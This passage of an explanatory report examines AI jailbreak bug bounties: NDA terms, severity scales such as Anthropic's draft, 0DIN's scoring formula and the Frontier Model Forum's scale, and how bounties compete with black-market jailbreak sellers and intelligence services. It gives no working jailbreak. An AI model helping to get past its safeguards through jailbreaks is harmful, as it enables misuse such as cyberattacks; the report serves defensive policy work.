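Developers could make some changes without waiting for a new organisation. Barton-Cooper and Gleave would let an NDA cover full prompts and harmful answers, but allow researchers to describe their work in general terms after a fix and to warn governments and other affected companies. They also want developers to publish their rubrics and let independent experts hear appeals. A company would need its leaders' approval to overrule an expert, and would count the decision in published statistics. Permission to warn other companies is probably the most urgent change, because without it an honest researcher may have to leave a known jailbreak working on other companies' models.

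### How severe is a jailbreak?

A common severity scale for jailbreaks would help developers decide what to fix first and help governments decide when to worry. The software industry has used one, the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), for about two decades. It scores a flaw from 0 to 10 based on how easily an attacker can exploit it and how much damage that would do. Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* argues that any security problem nobody will ever fully solve needs such a scale, because people have to choose what to deal with first.

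Anthropic published a draft scale for cyber jailbreaks in July 2026, after disagreeing with the US government about how serious the Fable 5 jailbreak was. Assessors score a jailbreak on four axes:

- capability gain, or how far it takes attackers beyond the tools they already have
- breadth, or how many different attacks it helps with
- ease of weaponisation, or how little effort and skill it takes to turn the method into a working attack
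- discoverability, or how easily an attacker could obtain the method

The total gives a Cyber Jailbreak Severity level from 0 to 4, where each level is meant to be several times more serious than the one below. If the capability gain is zero, the jailbreak stays at level 0 whatever its other scores. Assessors can raise the final level but not lower it. They might raise it, for example, if the jailbreak has already produced a dangerous new flaw in widely used software.

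Log4Shell shows how much Anthropic's scale differs from CVSS. It still has the maximum CVSS score of 10, because an unpatched server is as exposed today as it was in 2021. On Anthropic's scale, a jailbreak that led a model to find the flaw would have been serious in December 2021 but would be level 0 today.

0DIN uses a formula that ignores what attackers could do already. It appears in 0DIN's *Quantifying the Unruly*:

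score = 10 × (0.25V + 0.15M + 0.3R + 0.3F)

V is the share of tested companies whose models the jailbreak affects, and M is the share of tested models it affects. R is the share of harmful subjects it works on, and F is the average quality of the answers, from 0 to 1. 0DIN's *Jailbreak Evaluation* gives an example of a jailbreak that affects three of five companies and seven of ten models, works on two of three subjects, and produces answers with an average quality of 0.8, for a score of 6.95.

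Suppose a jailbreak works perfectly on every subject, but only on Fable 5. It affects one company in five and one model in ten, so it scores 6.65, slightly less than the mediocre jailbreak in 0DIN's example. This ranking might suit a programme that wants to warn as many companies as possible, but a government worried about misuse of the strongest model would want the Fable 5 jailbreak to rank higher.

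The Frontier Model Forum released version 1.0 of an industry scale in November 2026. In *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains*, Tom's Hardware noted that it closely resembled Anthropic's draft but could not confirm that Anthropic had helped to write it. The four factors are nearly the same, but the scoring has changed.

| | Anthropic's draft | Frontier Model Forum's version 1.0 |
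|---|---|---|
| Highest score for capability gain | 4 | 3 |
| What that score means | The model does expert-level work, or greatly speeds up experts, with severe consequences if misused | The jailbroken model attacks about as well as one without safeguards |
| How the factors combine | Assessors add all four scores | Two factors measure severity and two measure likelihood, and the totals are then added |
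| Final rating | Levels 0 to 4 | Low to critical |

The new definition of the highest score may be easier to apply, because a developer can run the same tests on a jailbroken model and on one without safeguards. Neither scale gives credit for help that attackers could easily get elsewhere. Tom's Hardware gives the example of flooding a website with traffic to knock it offline, a service that criminals already sell. The Forum adds that a jailbreak that scores zero may still be harmful, but falls under ordinary policies. Kumari reports in *Explained* that the Forum will test the scale on different jailbreaks and accept comments until 21 December 2026. The Forum advises against relying on the scale until then.

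Both published scales cover only cyber jailbreaks. The paid bounties are for biology jailbreaks, and the developers' rubrics for those are still private. A researcher therefore can't look up how Anthropic would rate a biology jailbreak that might earn $35,000.

Scoring discoverability also causes problems when a jailbreak is secret. Anthropic's draft gives zero on that axis to a method that takes months of specialist work to find, or that a trusted reporter keeps confidential. This is sensible for a reported jailbreak, because the developer wants to know how likely other people are to obtain it. But if an intelligence service already has the jailbreak, its obscurity doesn't protect anyone from that service. The service's best jailbreak could get a lower rating than an equally powerful one on a public forum, which the developer would probably fix within days.

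### Whom a bounty can influence

A bounty gives someone who finds a jailbreak an alternative to selling it secretly, so a buyer has to offer more. It also encourages other people to search, so the buyer's jailbreak may not last as long.

Suppose a jailbreak earns its buyer $20,000 a month and has a 25% chance of failing each month. It lasts four months on average, so it is worth about $80,000 to the buyer. If a bounty attracts enough researchers to double the chance of failure, the average life falls to two months and the value to $40,000. The finder would then earn more by taking OpenAI's $50,000 than by selling to the buyer. These figures are invented, but they show that a bounty can outbid a buyer without matching the price the buyer would have paid before the bounty existed.

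A dishonest finder could also sell the jailbreak first and claim the bounty afterwards. Buyers who expected this would pay less, or pay in instalments, as they do for exploits. The developer would still get a report, but perhaps too late to prevent the first attacks.

Current bounties probably put little pressure on criminal sellers, because those sellers can't easily take part. Trim, the Russian-speaking seller who claimed to depend on jailbreaks for income, would have had to give OpenAI a name and affiliation and pass its vetting. Anthropic has warned that researchers without a legitimate, well-paid channel might sell to the black market, yet its only channel open to everyone pays nothing. Opening its paid programmes to everyone would be risky, since Anthropic gives participants free access to attack its live classifiers. It could instead pay outsiders for finished jailbreaks without giving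 them special access.

Instead of claiming a bounty, many jailbreakers can publish their work for free and become better known. If they accept an NDA that forbids them from ever discussing their work, they give up the recognition they want most. Looser NDA terms might attract more of them than a larger reward would.

Money and credit don't influence an intelligence service that finds its own jailbreaks. Its staff are salaried, work in secret, and don't intend to sell what they find. A bounty can hurt the service only if an outsider reports a similar jailbreak and the developer's fix is broad enough to stop both. Even then, the service loses very little if its team can find another within a day.
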